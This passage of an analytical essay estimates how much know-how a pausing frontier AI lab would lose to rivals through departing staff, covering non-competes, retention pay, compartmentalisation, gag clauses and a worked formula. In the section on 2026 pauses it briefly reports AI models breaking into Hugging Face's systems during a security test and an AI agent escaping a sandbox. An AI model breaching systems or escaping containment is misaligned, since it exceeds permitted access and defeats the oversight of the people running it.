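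Google and DeepMind published both of these advances, so up to 2023 the largest improvements mostly reached competitors through papers. Private tricks probably accounted for a small share of the improvement. The evidence is weaker for 2026, because labs now publish less and because Gundlach and colleagues studied only the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning.

Labs do not apply even their own methods equally well every time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the more efficient models got about 41 times as much out of their computing power as the less efficient ones, after adjusting for release date and developer. Some of that gap exists because the models were built for different purposes, but it suggests that knowing a company's general methods guarantees much less than a secret recipe would.

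### Have the leading labs pulled ahead?

Some people think leading labs now hold methods that outsiders cannot match, and they can point to persistent gaps. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. It also finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. Tang Jie, of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the overall gap may be widening.

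A gap in ability can have causes other than secret methods, though. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, which could explain much of their lag even if all three used the same methods. Distillation also makes a competitor's methods look better than they are, so a competitor can come close to the leader without having found its secrets.

Better reasons to expect private methods to last longer in future are that leading labs can use their best models to speed up their own research, and can keep those models to themselves or to selected customers. Withholding the models would deprive competitors of outputs to distill and of the knowledge that a new approach works. It would also hide the best evidence that methods are staying private longer, since outsiders usually learn how long a secret lasted only after it has spread. The four-month average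 for o1 therefore probably understates how long methods that are invisible from outside stay private. OpenAI has never published o1's full recipe, and some of its details may still be secret even though competitors long ago matched its results.

### What is left for a leaver to pass on

Departing staff help a rival only to the extent that they bring know-how it would not soon have gained another way. Suppose a researcher who knew the whole o1 recipe had joined one of the four labs on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and the lab then needed 90 days for a new training run. That is close to the three months that Epoch AI uses as an illustration. DeepSeek would have gained no time, because it released its first reasoning model after 69 days anyway. Google would have saved 8 days, xAI 70 and Anthropic 75. The new model might also have been better than the one each lab released, because the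 researcher would have known about OpenAI's failed experiments and had the tacit knowledge to keep the run stable.

The same researcher could have saved a rival up to ten months more by leaving in November 2023, when OpenAI was already working on the method but nobody outside could see the results. The method was less complete then, so the saving would have been smaller. But unreleased methods are the ones a rival is least likely to get except through departing staff, and a lab that paused might keep its methods unreleased throughout the pause.

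## Google DeepMind's non-competes and other ways to keep know-how in

If a lab's unreleased methods get out mainly through what departing staff remember, the lab could protect those methods by making staff wait before joining a rival. California's section 16600 rules this out, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where employers can still use non-competes. In April 2025 Business Insider, citing former employees, reported that some DeepMind engineers working on the Gemini models had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones. At least some of them stayed on full pay while they waited. Nobody outside Google knows how many people have signed such terms.

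Some researchers resented the non-competes. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that spring that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape a notice period or non-compete. He was recruiting for a rival, which gave him a reason to object, but former employees made similar complaints to Business Insider. One doubted that any company would hire someone who could not start for a year. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

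### How English courts judge a non-compete

"Legitimate interests" is a legal term. A non-compete in Britain is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). It must protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets or customer relationships, and go no further than that interest requires. Avoiding competition is not a legitimate interest, and neither is keeping an employee's general skill from a rival.

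English judges know that secrets and skills are hard to separate, but unlike California's, they have treated this as a reason to enforce non-competes. In *Littlewoods v Harris* (1977), the Court of Appeal enforced a 12-month non-compete against a director of a mail-order company who wanted to join its main competitor. Lord Denning reasoned that a promise to keep secrets is hard to enforce, because it is difficult to say which information is confidential and to prove that anyone has used it. The employer could therefore reasonably keep the director away from the competitor for a time.

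The same argument would help DeepMind, but the speed of AI research would make its longest non-competes harder to justify. If rivals usually catch up with a new method within months, a court may see no need for a researcher to wait a year before joining one. The Department for Business and Trade says courts are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

Few departing employees are likely to test a non-compete in court, because the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs and a lawsuit could take up much of the waiting period. In a YouGov survey that the department cites, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce a non-compete. A clause can therefore delay people even if it is invalid.

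### Reform in Britain, retreat in Washington

The department's paper, issued in November 2025, set out several options: a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, or a combination. The previous government had announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it. A three-month limit would cut DeepMind's reported terms by half or three-quarters. A ban below a certain salary would probably not affect them, since one suggested threshold was £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, 2025) and most researchers whom rival labs want to hire earn more than that. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the main options do not require employers to pay people during a non-compete, as France, Germany and Italy do.

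On 9 October 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised legislation on non-competes, as AI start-ups had urged. The month before, Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter signed by 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reported that financial and consulting lobby groups wanted the government to reform non-competes rather than scrap them.

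The government has not said what the new law will contain. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) noted that the announcement did not explain how the law would work, and Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* found little more detail in the Budget later that month. *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported that the proposals were still to come in early November. Until Parliament acts, the old test applies to DeepMind's contracts.

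Even a complete ban on non-competes might change little. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use garden leave more, which delays leavers in much the same way. Finance and large technology companies already use notice periods of up to 18 months (Lyon, 2026, *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at long notice periods too. If it doesn't restrict them, DeepMind could delay its researchers for as long as it does now.

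American policy has moved the other way. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The FTC now challenges individual employers and has opened an inquiry, leaving general rules to the states. Florida has allowed non-competes of up to four years for highly paid staff since July 2025. None of this affects labs in California, where state law bans non-competes.

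### What a 12-month delay is worth

Suppose that a secret loses half its value to a rival every six months, because other labs find it independently or replace it with something better. The share of its value left after a delay is then:

share left = (1/2)^(delay ÷ half-life)

Over a 12-month delay, the secret's value halves twice, leaving a quarter. The table shows the share left for other delays and half-lives.

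| Half-life of the secret | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

A secret whose value has a half-life of six months would lose only 29 per cent of it during a three-month non-compete, the longest that Britain's abandoned limit would have allowed. Over 12 months, a secret loses 94 per cent of its value if the half-life is three months, but only half if it is a year. The delay starts when the researcher last sees new work, which may be well before the non-compete begins. If a lab cuts off access on the day someone resigns, three months' notice and a 12-month non-compete create a 15-month delay, after which a secret with a six-month half-life keeps only 18 per cent of its value.

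Real secrets lose value less smoothly than this. A training recipe may keep most of its value until a competitor publishes something similar, then lose nearly all of it in a day. A negative result can stay valuable much longer if nobody else has a reason to run the experiment.

A non-compete can destroy most of the value of a recipe, but it mainly postpones the transfer of tacit knowledge, which stays useful even when others have it too. An engineer who can tell a harmless jump in the loss from a serious fault will still be useful after rivals have published the recipe. A year away from large training runs would leave the engineer rusty and unfamiliar with the newest tools, but much of the skill would probably return within weeks of starting work. If the engineer lost a tenth of the skill, the rival would still get the rest, a year late.

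A non-compete also works only if it covers everyone who knows the secret. Google has many AI researchers in California, and any of them who worked on the same Gemini model as a colleague in London could join a competitor the day after leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Zeki, 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. These figures do not separate UK from US staff or show how long anyone waited, but DeepMind's non-competes have clearly not kept its researchers away from its main rivals.

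### Silicon Valley and Michigan

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known argument against non-competes in a 1999 article in the *New York University Law Review*. He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had been a serious competitor until its minicomputer companies declined in the 1980s. Earlier writers had attributed the regions' different fortunes to culture, because engineers changed jobs freely in California but tended to stay in Massachusetts. Gilson thought the law had helped to create that culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California had refused to since the 1870s, so knowledge spread between Californian companies whether or not they wanted it to.

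According to Gilson, each company wants to keep its own staff, but all of them gain if everyone's staff can move. The British start-ups that lobbied Burnham made the same argument, describing "a classic collective action problem", Lyon reports. This is a good explanation of why regions benefit from mobility, but a comparison of two regions that differed in many other ways cannot prove it. Gilson also warned lawmakers to consider the particular industry before copying California.

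Michigan provided a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently without noticing, while reforming competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used this change in a 2009 article in *Management Science*. They followed inventors through American patent records, counting a move whenever someone who had patented for one company later patented for another. They compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change in other states that still did not enforce non-competes, and allowed for the troubles of Michigan's car industry.

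Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The fall was roughly 15 or 16 per cent for those whose skills were specific to their company or who worked in a narrow technical field. AI researchers at frontier labs resemble these specialists, so the average probably understates the effect on them. However, the method doesn't count anyone who moved without patenting at both companies, and AI labs offer far larger rewards for moving than Michigan's manufacturers did in the 1980s.

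Most departures would still happen after a 16 per cent reduction. Non-competes may also push people to move elsewhere. Later work by Marx and Fleming with Jasjit Singh found that Michigan's change encouraged inventors to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes. A British researcher who expects to change jobs within a few years has the same reason to choose San Francisco over London.

The evidence on whether non-competes slow research is mixed. The FTC estimated that banning them would raise patenting by 20 to 34 per cent a year but might reduce spending on research and development by up to 8.1 per cent. The Department for Business and Trade cites both figures and concludes that economists do not agree. Non-competes may encourage employers to share more information with staff, and the department expects that some employers would restrict information internally if they could no longer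 use non-competes.

### Paying people to stay

Retention pay is the only common measure that keeps every kind of know-how, including tacit knowledge, because the researcher stays. Labs usually pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. In August 2025, after Meta's recruiting campaign, The Verge reported that OpenAI had given about 1,000 research and engineering staff special awards worth up to millions of dollars each, spread over two years.

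Shares stop giving staff a reason to stay once staff can sell them, as xAI found with Xuechen Li. A rival can also compensate a recruit for whatever they give up. If a researcher would lose $10 million in unvested shares, Meta could add $10 million to its offer, so the shares make hiring more expensive without preventing it. Shares also give staff little reason to stay if they expect the company's value to fall, as they might if it stopped training new models while its competitors continued.

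Retention pay is expensive but hardly slows research. The main harm to research is that some people stay for their shares after they stop wanting to do the work.

### Telling fewer people

A lab can also limit what departing staff know. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI kept some technology on computers with no internet connection, controlled entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocked outside connections unless staff had permission. It also limited knowledge of important projects to small groups. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

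These limits protect recipes and negative results, and the computer controls protect files. They protect tacit knowledge less well, because the engineers who run the training have to see it happen. But they prevent any one departing employee from knowing how everything fits together. Not having that knowledge also held back the British veterans of Los Alamos.

Compartments probably slow research more than any of the other measures. A researcher outside the group may repeat an experiment that has already failed inside it, or never hear about a bug they could have explained. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own work required. Robert Oppenheimer still held a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos for staff from different divisions, because their problems overlapped. Work on a frontier model overlaps in a similar way, since a choice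 about data can cause a fault that appears only in reinforcement learning.

Restricting publication to protect know-how could also lead a lab to lose the researchers who have it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and would hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. Fortune reports that Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. DeepMind now hires about two people in research and advanced engineering roles for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12. Competitors were also offering very high pay, so the timing does not prove that the publication rules caused the drop.

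### Exit checks and travel limits

Exit checks protect files but almost nothing else. One example is a log search, which xAI skipped when Li resigned. A lab can also close the person's accounts and recover devices before the last day. These measures don't slow research, but the checks work less well if departing staff know what to expect, as Apple says OpenAI's recruits did.

Chinese companies and officials have reportedly gone further. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to its parent company, High-Flyer, and could not travel abroad freely. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

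Travel limits can keep all kinds of remembered know-how, including tacit knowledge, from foreign rivals, because staff can neither work abroad nor discuss their work at conferences there. They don't stop staff from joining domestic rivals. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, was leading AI research at the phone maker Xiaomi by late 2025. The limits also cut researchers off from informal conversations with foreign colleagues and could discourage talented people from joining. An American or British lab could not lawfully confiscate its employees' passports, and would lose many employees if it tried.

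### Can secrecy terms silence safety concerns?

Contract terms that stop departing staff from sharing know-how can also stop them from giving warnings. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from the terms.

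In a similar dispute in 2026, DeepMind staff objected to a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, which they said could stop them from raising safety concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, says most of the London staff had signed the clause when they joined, and that it is unclear whether Google could enforce it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google said it did not apply the ban to former employees and had changed its contracts for new staff, but that researchers wanted it to amend the old ones too. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who objected to Google's work for Israel, with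 helping to force the change.

A ban on criticism doesn't protect know-how. A former employee can call a lab reckless without revealing any training settings, so a lab could drop the ban without helping its competitors. Confidentiality agreements are harder to judge, because a researcher may be unable to show that a model is dangerous without describing how the lab trained or tested it.

The law partly deals with this by letting people tell the authorities things they may not tell a competitor. The DTSA protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. But a lab can build something dangerous without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of these cases for employees who assess or manage serious risks at frontier developers. They can report a specific and substantial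 danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not forbid these reports or punish them for making one. British law voids any contract term that prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure, which includes reporting dangers to health and safety.

These protections cover reports to the authorities much better than statements to the press, and they cannot help someone who never saw the problem. If only 20 people know how a lab trained its newest model, rivals have fewer people to recruit for the secret, but there are also fewer potential whistleblowers. Such a lab could give its safety staff, and outside evaluators with a duty of confidentiality, access to all the restricted information. A few more people could then leave with the secrets, but that risk is small compared with having nobody in a position to notice a problem.

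## What a pausing lab would hand to rivals: a worked estimate

No frontier lab has halted frontier training for long enough to show how many of its researchers would leave or what they would take with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, but only partly and for weeks at a time. Any estimate of what a pausing lab would hand to competitors therefore depends on assumptions. Under mid-range assumptions, departures during a pause would give a well-equipped rival about half a month more progress than ordinary turnover would. Other defensible assumptions put the extra progress anywhere from a day to a month and a half.

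### The short pauses of 2026

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models, because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated training environment. By 23 October it had resumed training its most advanced models (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

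Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, back at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It says no particular incident prompted the decision. It will wait longer if its safety work falls short by January, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (爱范儿, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

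None of these pauses tested whether researchers would leave, because staff could expect to return to frontier work within weeks, and changing jobs often takes longer. Neither company has published how many people left. Researchers did have somewhere to go in August, when Meta was pressing ahead while OpenAI slowed down (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026)). 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) recounts that some online commenters linked the August pause to recent departures of OpenAI managers and suspected that safety was an excuse for a disappointing training run. But those managers had left before the announcement, so their departures are not evidence that a pause drives people away.

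### Know-how and extra labour

A rival that hires a researcher from a pausing lab gets that person's know-how and their labour. The labour would be just as useful if the researcher had come from anywhere else, so it should not count as something the lab handed over. The rival also benefits from the labour every month, whereas it learns a secret only once.

The labour can still matter a good deal. Suppose two labs have 1,000 researchers each, one pauses for a year, and 150 of its researchers move to the other at the start of the pause. The hiring lab now has 15 per cent more researchers. If its progress rose in proportion, it would do 13.8 months of work in 12, a gain of 1.8 months. But researchers share a limited supply of chips, so the true gain would be smaller. If 15 per cent more people produced 5 per cent more progress, the lab would gain 0.6 months.

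Perhaps 50 of the 150 would have moved in an ordinary year. If so, the pause would account for about two-thirds of the gain, or 0.4 to 1.2 months. The estimates that follow cover only know-how.

### The chance that a secret reaches a rival

Suppose that *k* people know a secret and that each of them joins a given rival with probability *q* over the period in question. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them joins is (1 − q) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one does, and so could pass on the secret, is:

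P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The table uses 5 per cent for ordinary times and 15 per cent for a pause.

| People who know the secret | P if q = 5% | P if q = 15% | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 33 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 32 |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | less than 1 |

Extra departures matter most for secrets that a small group knows. A method that 100 people know will almost certainly reach the rival with or without a pause, and a method that one person knows will probably stay in the lab even if three times as many people leave. Between those extremes, a pause can make the lab likely to lose a secret it would probably have kept. A lab that plans to pause could therefore concentrate on keeping the ten or so people behind each of its most valuable methods, which costs far less than persuading a thousand to stay.

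A probability of 15 per cent for a single rival is high. If four rivals each hired at that rate, 60 per cent of the people who knew the secret would have left. The figure is more realistic if one rival attracts most of the leavers.

Even ordinary turnover spreads know-how widely when a lab has several rivals. If 20 people know a secret and each has a 5 per cent chance of joining each of four rivals, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one rival gets the secret, but only a 64 per cent chance that a particular rival gets it directly.

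#### Teams that leave together

People do not really decide independently whether to leave. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who led DeepMind's AlphaFold project, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and that two of the main contributors to AlphaFold 3, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed. 新智元 also reports that Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. The news outlet Yicai reported that the Google engineer Jeff Dean left in August with several senior colleagues to start a company.

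If people move in groups, a secret is less likely to reach the rival. Suppose the 20 people who know it work in four teams of five, and each team stays or goes as a unit. There are then only four independent decisions, and P falls from 64 to 19 per cent in ordinary times and from 96 to 48 per cent in a pause.

But a rival that gets a whole team can use much more of what the team knows. Its members remember different parts of the work and are used to solving problems together, whereas the British veterans of Los Alamos could not fill in the areas none of them had worked on. With group departures, the pausing lab will therefore more often lose nothing to rivals, but will occasionally lose nearly everything a team knows.

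A shared reason for leaving has a similar effect even if people go to the rival one by one. For example, a pause might be equally likely to upset nobody, making q zero, or everyone, making q 10 per cent. The average q is still 5 per cent, but the chance that a secret known to 20 people reaches the rival falls from 64 per cent to 44 per cent.

### How many months the know-how is worth

A secret that reaches a rival does not close the whole gap between the two labs. Part of the gap comes from computing power and data, and the rival may already know the secret or be unable to apply it. The expected loss is therefore:

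months handed over = lead × share of the lead due to know-how × P × share the rival can use

This estimate assumes that a lab has a six-month lead, half of it due to know-how, and that a rival can use half of the know-how it receives. Twenty people know the relevant secrets. If each has a 5 per cent chance (q) of taking them to the rival in ordinary times, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.64. The lab then hands over 6 × 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.5, or about one month of its lead. If q rises to 15 per cent during a pause, it hands over about 1.4 months. Only the difference, about half a month, is due to the pause.

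The low and high cases below keep the same number of people and the same two values of q, and change everything else.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in months | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Share of the lead due to know-how | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share the rival can use | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Months handed over in ordinary times | 0.06 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Months handed over in a pause | 0.09 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
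| Months added by the pause | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The share the rival can use accounts for most of this spread. Raising that share alone from 0.1 to 0.8 moves the central estimate for a pause from 0.3 months to 2.3. Raising the lead from three months to nine moves the estimate only from 0.7 to 2.2, and changing the share due to know-how moves it from 0.9 to 2.0.

The number of people who know the secret can matter even more for the months that the pause itself adds. If 100 people know it, the pause adds only a few hours in the central case, because the know-how would have leaked anyway. If 10 people know it, the pause adds 0.6 months. A real lead consists of many secrets, some of them widely known within the lab. If 5 people know a third of the know-how, 20 know another third and 100 know the rest, the pause adds about 0.3 months.

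These are averages, and no lab's actual loss would match them. In the central case with a single secret, the lab loses 1.5 months if the secret reaches the rival and nothing otherwise.

### Where the inputs come from

#### Departures

Data on where researchers go are better than data on how many leave. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind join Anthropic. This matches the figure from the research firm Zeki and may come from the same data. The article also says Jeff Dean joined Anthropic, but Yicai reports that he left to start a company, so the individual records may not be reliable.

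If a quarter of all leavers go to the most popular rival, q is a quarter of the departure rate. A q of 5 per cent means that 20 per cent of the people who know a secret leave, and a q of 15 per cent means that 60 per cent do.

The best-known departure rates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. In 2025 it reported that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of its staff over two years, DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. These figures imply that 11 to 18 per cent left each year. A quarter of that is roughly 3 to 5 per cent, so 5 per cent is a reasonable, slightly high value for an ordinary year. But SignalFire invests in technology companies, and its figures cover all kinds of staff and predate the moves of 2026.

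The people who know the most may leave more often than the average employee. In a single week of June 2026, Google lost both Jumper and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, who went to OpenAI (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). In July, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, resigned, saying she was exhausted. Two days later, according to 新智元, reports said she would lead OpenAI's research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Such cases attract attention because they are unusual, so they can't show how often these people leave.

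The figure of 15 per cent for a pause rests on an assumption, unsupported by data, that a pause would triple the number of people who leave for a given rival.

#### The lead

Dario Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months is consistent with this.

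So a leading lab is probably ahead of its closest American competitor by less than the six months used in the central case. A three-month lead would halve the result, so a pause would add about a quarter of a month.

However, gaps between public models may understate a lab's actual lead. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's tests in August suggested its Astra model, which outsiders could not use at the time, might have "critical" cybersecurity abilities. A lab that paused just before a release would have a larger lead than its public models showed. But its rivals also have unreleased models, so the gap between unreleased models may be no wider than the gap between public ones.

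#### The share due to know-how

This input is mostly guesswork. Computing power explains most of the improvement in frontier models over the years, but a gap between two labs with similar numbers of chips must come from something else, such as methods, data or organisation. A share of 0.5 or more seems reasonable for a rival like Meta or Google, and 0.3 or less for a Chinese developer with a tenth of the computing power.

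#### The share a rival can use

The spread of reasoning models gives a rough check. The hypothetical recruit who knew the whole o1 recipe would have cut the time each lab took to release its own reasoning model by 45 per cent at Anthropic, 44 per cent at xAI, 8 per cent at Google and not at all at DeepSeek.

The central value of 50 per cent is therefore a generous estimate of what the rival saves. With the average of the four instead, about 24 per cent, the pause adds only a week. But o1's release showed everyone that the method worked. A recruit who described a method nobody outside had seen could save a rival more, so the high case uses 80 per cent.

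### Reasons the estimate may be wrong

#### Old knowledge and scarce chips

Someone who leaves a paused lab knows only what it had discovered before the pause. If a secret loses half its value every six months, a researcher who leaves six months into the pause takes knowledge worth half as much as one who leaves on the first day. That would cut the central estimate for a pause from 1.4 months to 0.7.

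When a lab is active, each new group of leavers also brings fresh discoveries to rivals. A paused lab makes fewer discoveries, particularly of the kind that appear only in a large training run. After a year, ordinary turnover at an active lab could well pass more useful know-how to rivals than heavier turnover at a paused one. But if the paused lab's researchers continue to invent training methods and just don't use them at scale, people who leave late will still know something new.

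A rival also needs chips to benefit. If it has just begun a three-month training run, it may be unable to use a new recipe until the next one, unless it is willing to abandon the current run and lose what it has spent. The formula accounts for such delays only through the share the rival can use.

#### People who stay, and people who join

A lab that pauses can give its frontier researchers other work. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other projects. 爱范儿 adds that it had already moved several dozen, and that the new group includes senior technical leaders. These people know a great deal that a competitor would want. While they stay, they don't take that knowledge to a rival, and what they know about training gradually becomes less valuable. Some may dislike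 the new work and leave anyway, but later than if Anthropic had given them nothing to do.

A paused lab can also afford to pay its staff. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, observes that Anthropic's revenue would continue during a pause. The blogger meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic's interest in pausing, but the revenue could also pay salaries. It would last only until competitors' newer models drew customers away.

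Some people might even join because of a pause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates name such practices partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. If so, the practices attract fewer people than Amodei thinks. According to 新智元, Amodei has warned staff that more and more recruits come for the money rather than the mission. Those recruits may have little reason to stay at a company that falls behind.

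Many researchers want the industry to slow down. In July, 1,134 people at labs including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about the pace of AI development, according to Constantin. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says the letter called for preparations so that labs could slow down if necessary. Signing such a letter is much easier than staying at a company whose shares are falling, and the signatories may have wanted all labs to slow down together. Still, the letter suggests that a pause would not make everyone leave.

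If a pause reduced q to 3 per cent, a secret known to 20 people would have a 46 per cent chance of reaching the rival. In the central case, the lab would hand over 0.7 months, less than in ordinary times. This seems less likely than an increase in departures, at least for a long pause, but the evidence does not rule it out.

#### Know-how that sits in AI systems

By mid-2026, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An engineer who wrote a training system by hand could remember how it was organised and rebuild much of it elsewhere, while one who had an AI agent write it and then checked the results may remember what it does but few of the details. More of the know-how is then in the code, the agents' experiment records and the instructions staff have written for the agents. A departing engineer cannot take any of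 these without copying files.

A lab's strongest internal models are part of its lead because they speed up its research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models' capabilities. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. It could hardly act as a speed limit unless the models made a real difference to research. A researcher who leaves for a competitor loses access to the old lab's models and has to work with whatever models the new lab has.

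But AI agents also make it easier to use what a departing researcher remembers. The researcher might recall only that a certain kind of training data helped. Previously, a new team might have needed weeks to turn this into a working method. Agents can now write the code and test dozens of versions in days, if the rival has the chips. Remembering what failed is equally useful, because the agents can skip it.

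So the share of the lead that people can carry in their heads has probably fallen, while the share of it that a rival can use has probably risen. These changes partly cancel out in the formula, but they also mean that someone who chose the experiments would now have more to offer a rival than someone who was good at implementing them.

### Does flight defeat a pause by one lab?

The case against pausing alone is that the researchers most eager to work at the frontier, who often know the most about it, would leave first. Competitors would gain their labour and know-how while the pausing lab stood still. A less cautious company would soon lead, and the pausing lab would have fewer people and less influence over what happened next. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues that if things had an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic moving fast, but only 60 per cent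 with anyone else doing so, stopping alone would be a bad choice.

Amodei similarly calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage.

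These are serious objections to a long unilateral pause, but departures add little to them. If a lab with a six-month lead pauses for six months, it will lose the whole lead even if nobody resigns, because its rivals continue training. In the central case, the know-how that leaks because of the pause lets a rival catch up half a month sooner. The labour that rivals gain over six months might save them another 0.2 to 0.6 months. So the lab could pause for about five months, instead of six, before a rival caught up.

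Whatever the size of its lead, the lab loses the same fraction of it through the pause, equal to the know-how share, times the rise in P, times the share the rival can use. In the central case this is 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5, or 8 per cent. In the high case it is 18 per cent. Leaking know-how should seldom change the mind of someone who thinks a five-month pause is worth the competitive disadvantage. The fact that rivals keep going is already a stronger reason to oppose a unilateral pause.

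A pause of six weeks gives people even less reason to leave. A researcher at Anthropic who resigned in December over the delay might not have settled into a new job before pretraining began in January. The delay itself would hurt the lab more than the departures. Amodei calls it "very substantial", and it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Departures could defeat a pause that had no end date. Staff who expected to return to frontier training might wait a few months, but fewer would wait for years, and each departure would give those who remained another reason to go. A lab that lost most of its experienced engineers might be unable to resume quickly, even if it kept every file and its rivals learned no secrets. The formula omits this loss because it counts only what rivals gain.

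Departing staff might also start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did. The formula estimates what one existing rival gains, so it leaves out the effect of a new one. A new company would take longer than an established lab to use what its founders knew, because it would first have to raise money and get chips. But if it succeeded, the pausing lab would have one more competitor to persuade to slow down.

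### How a joint limit would change where people go

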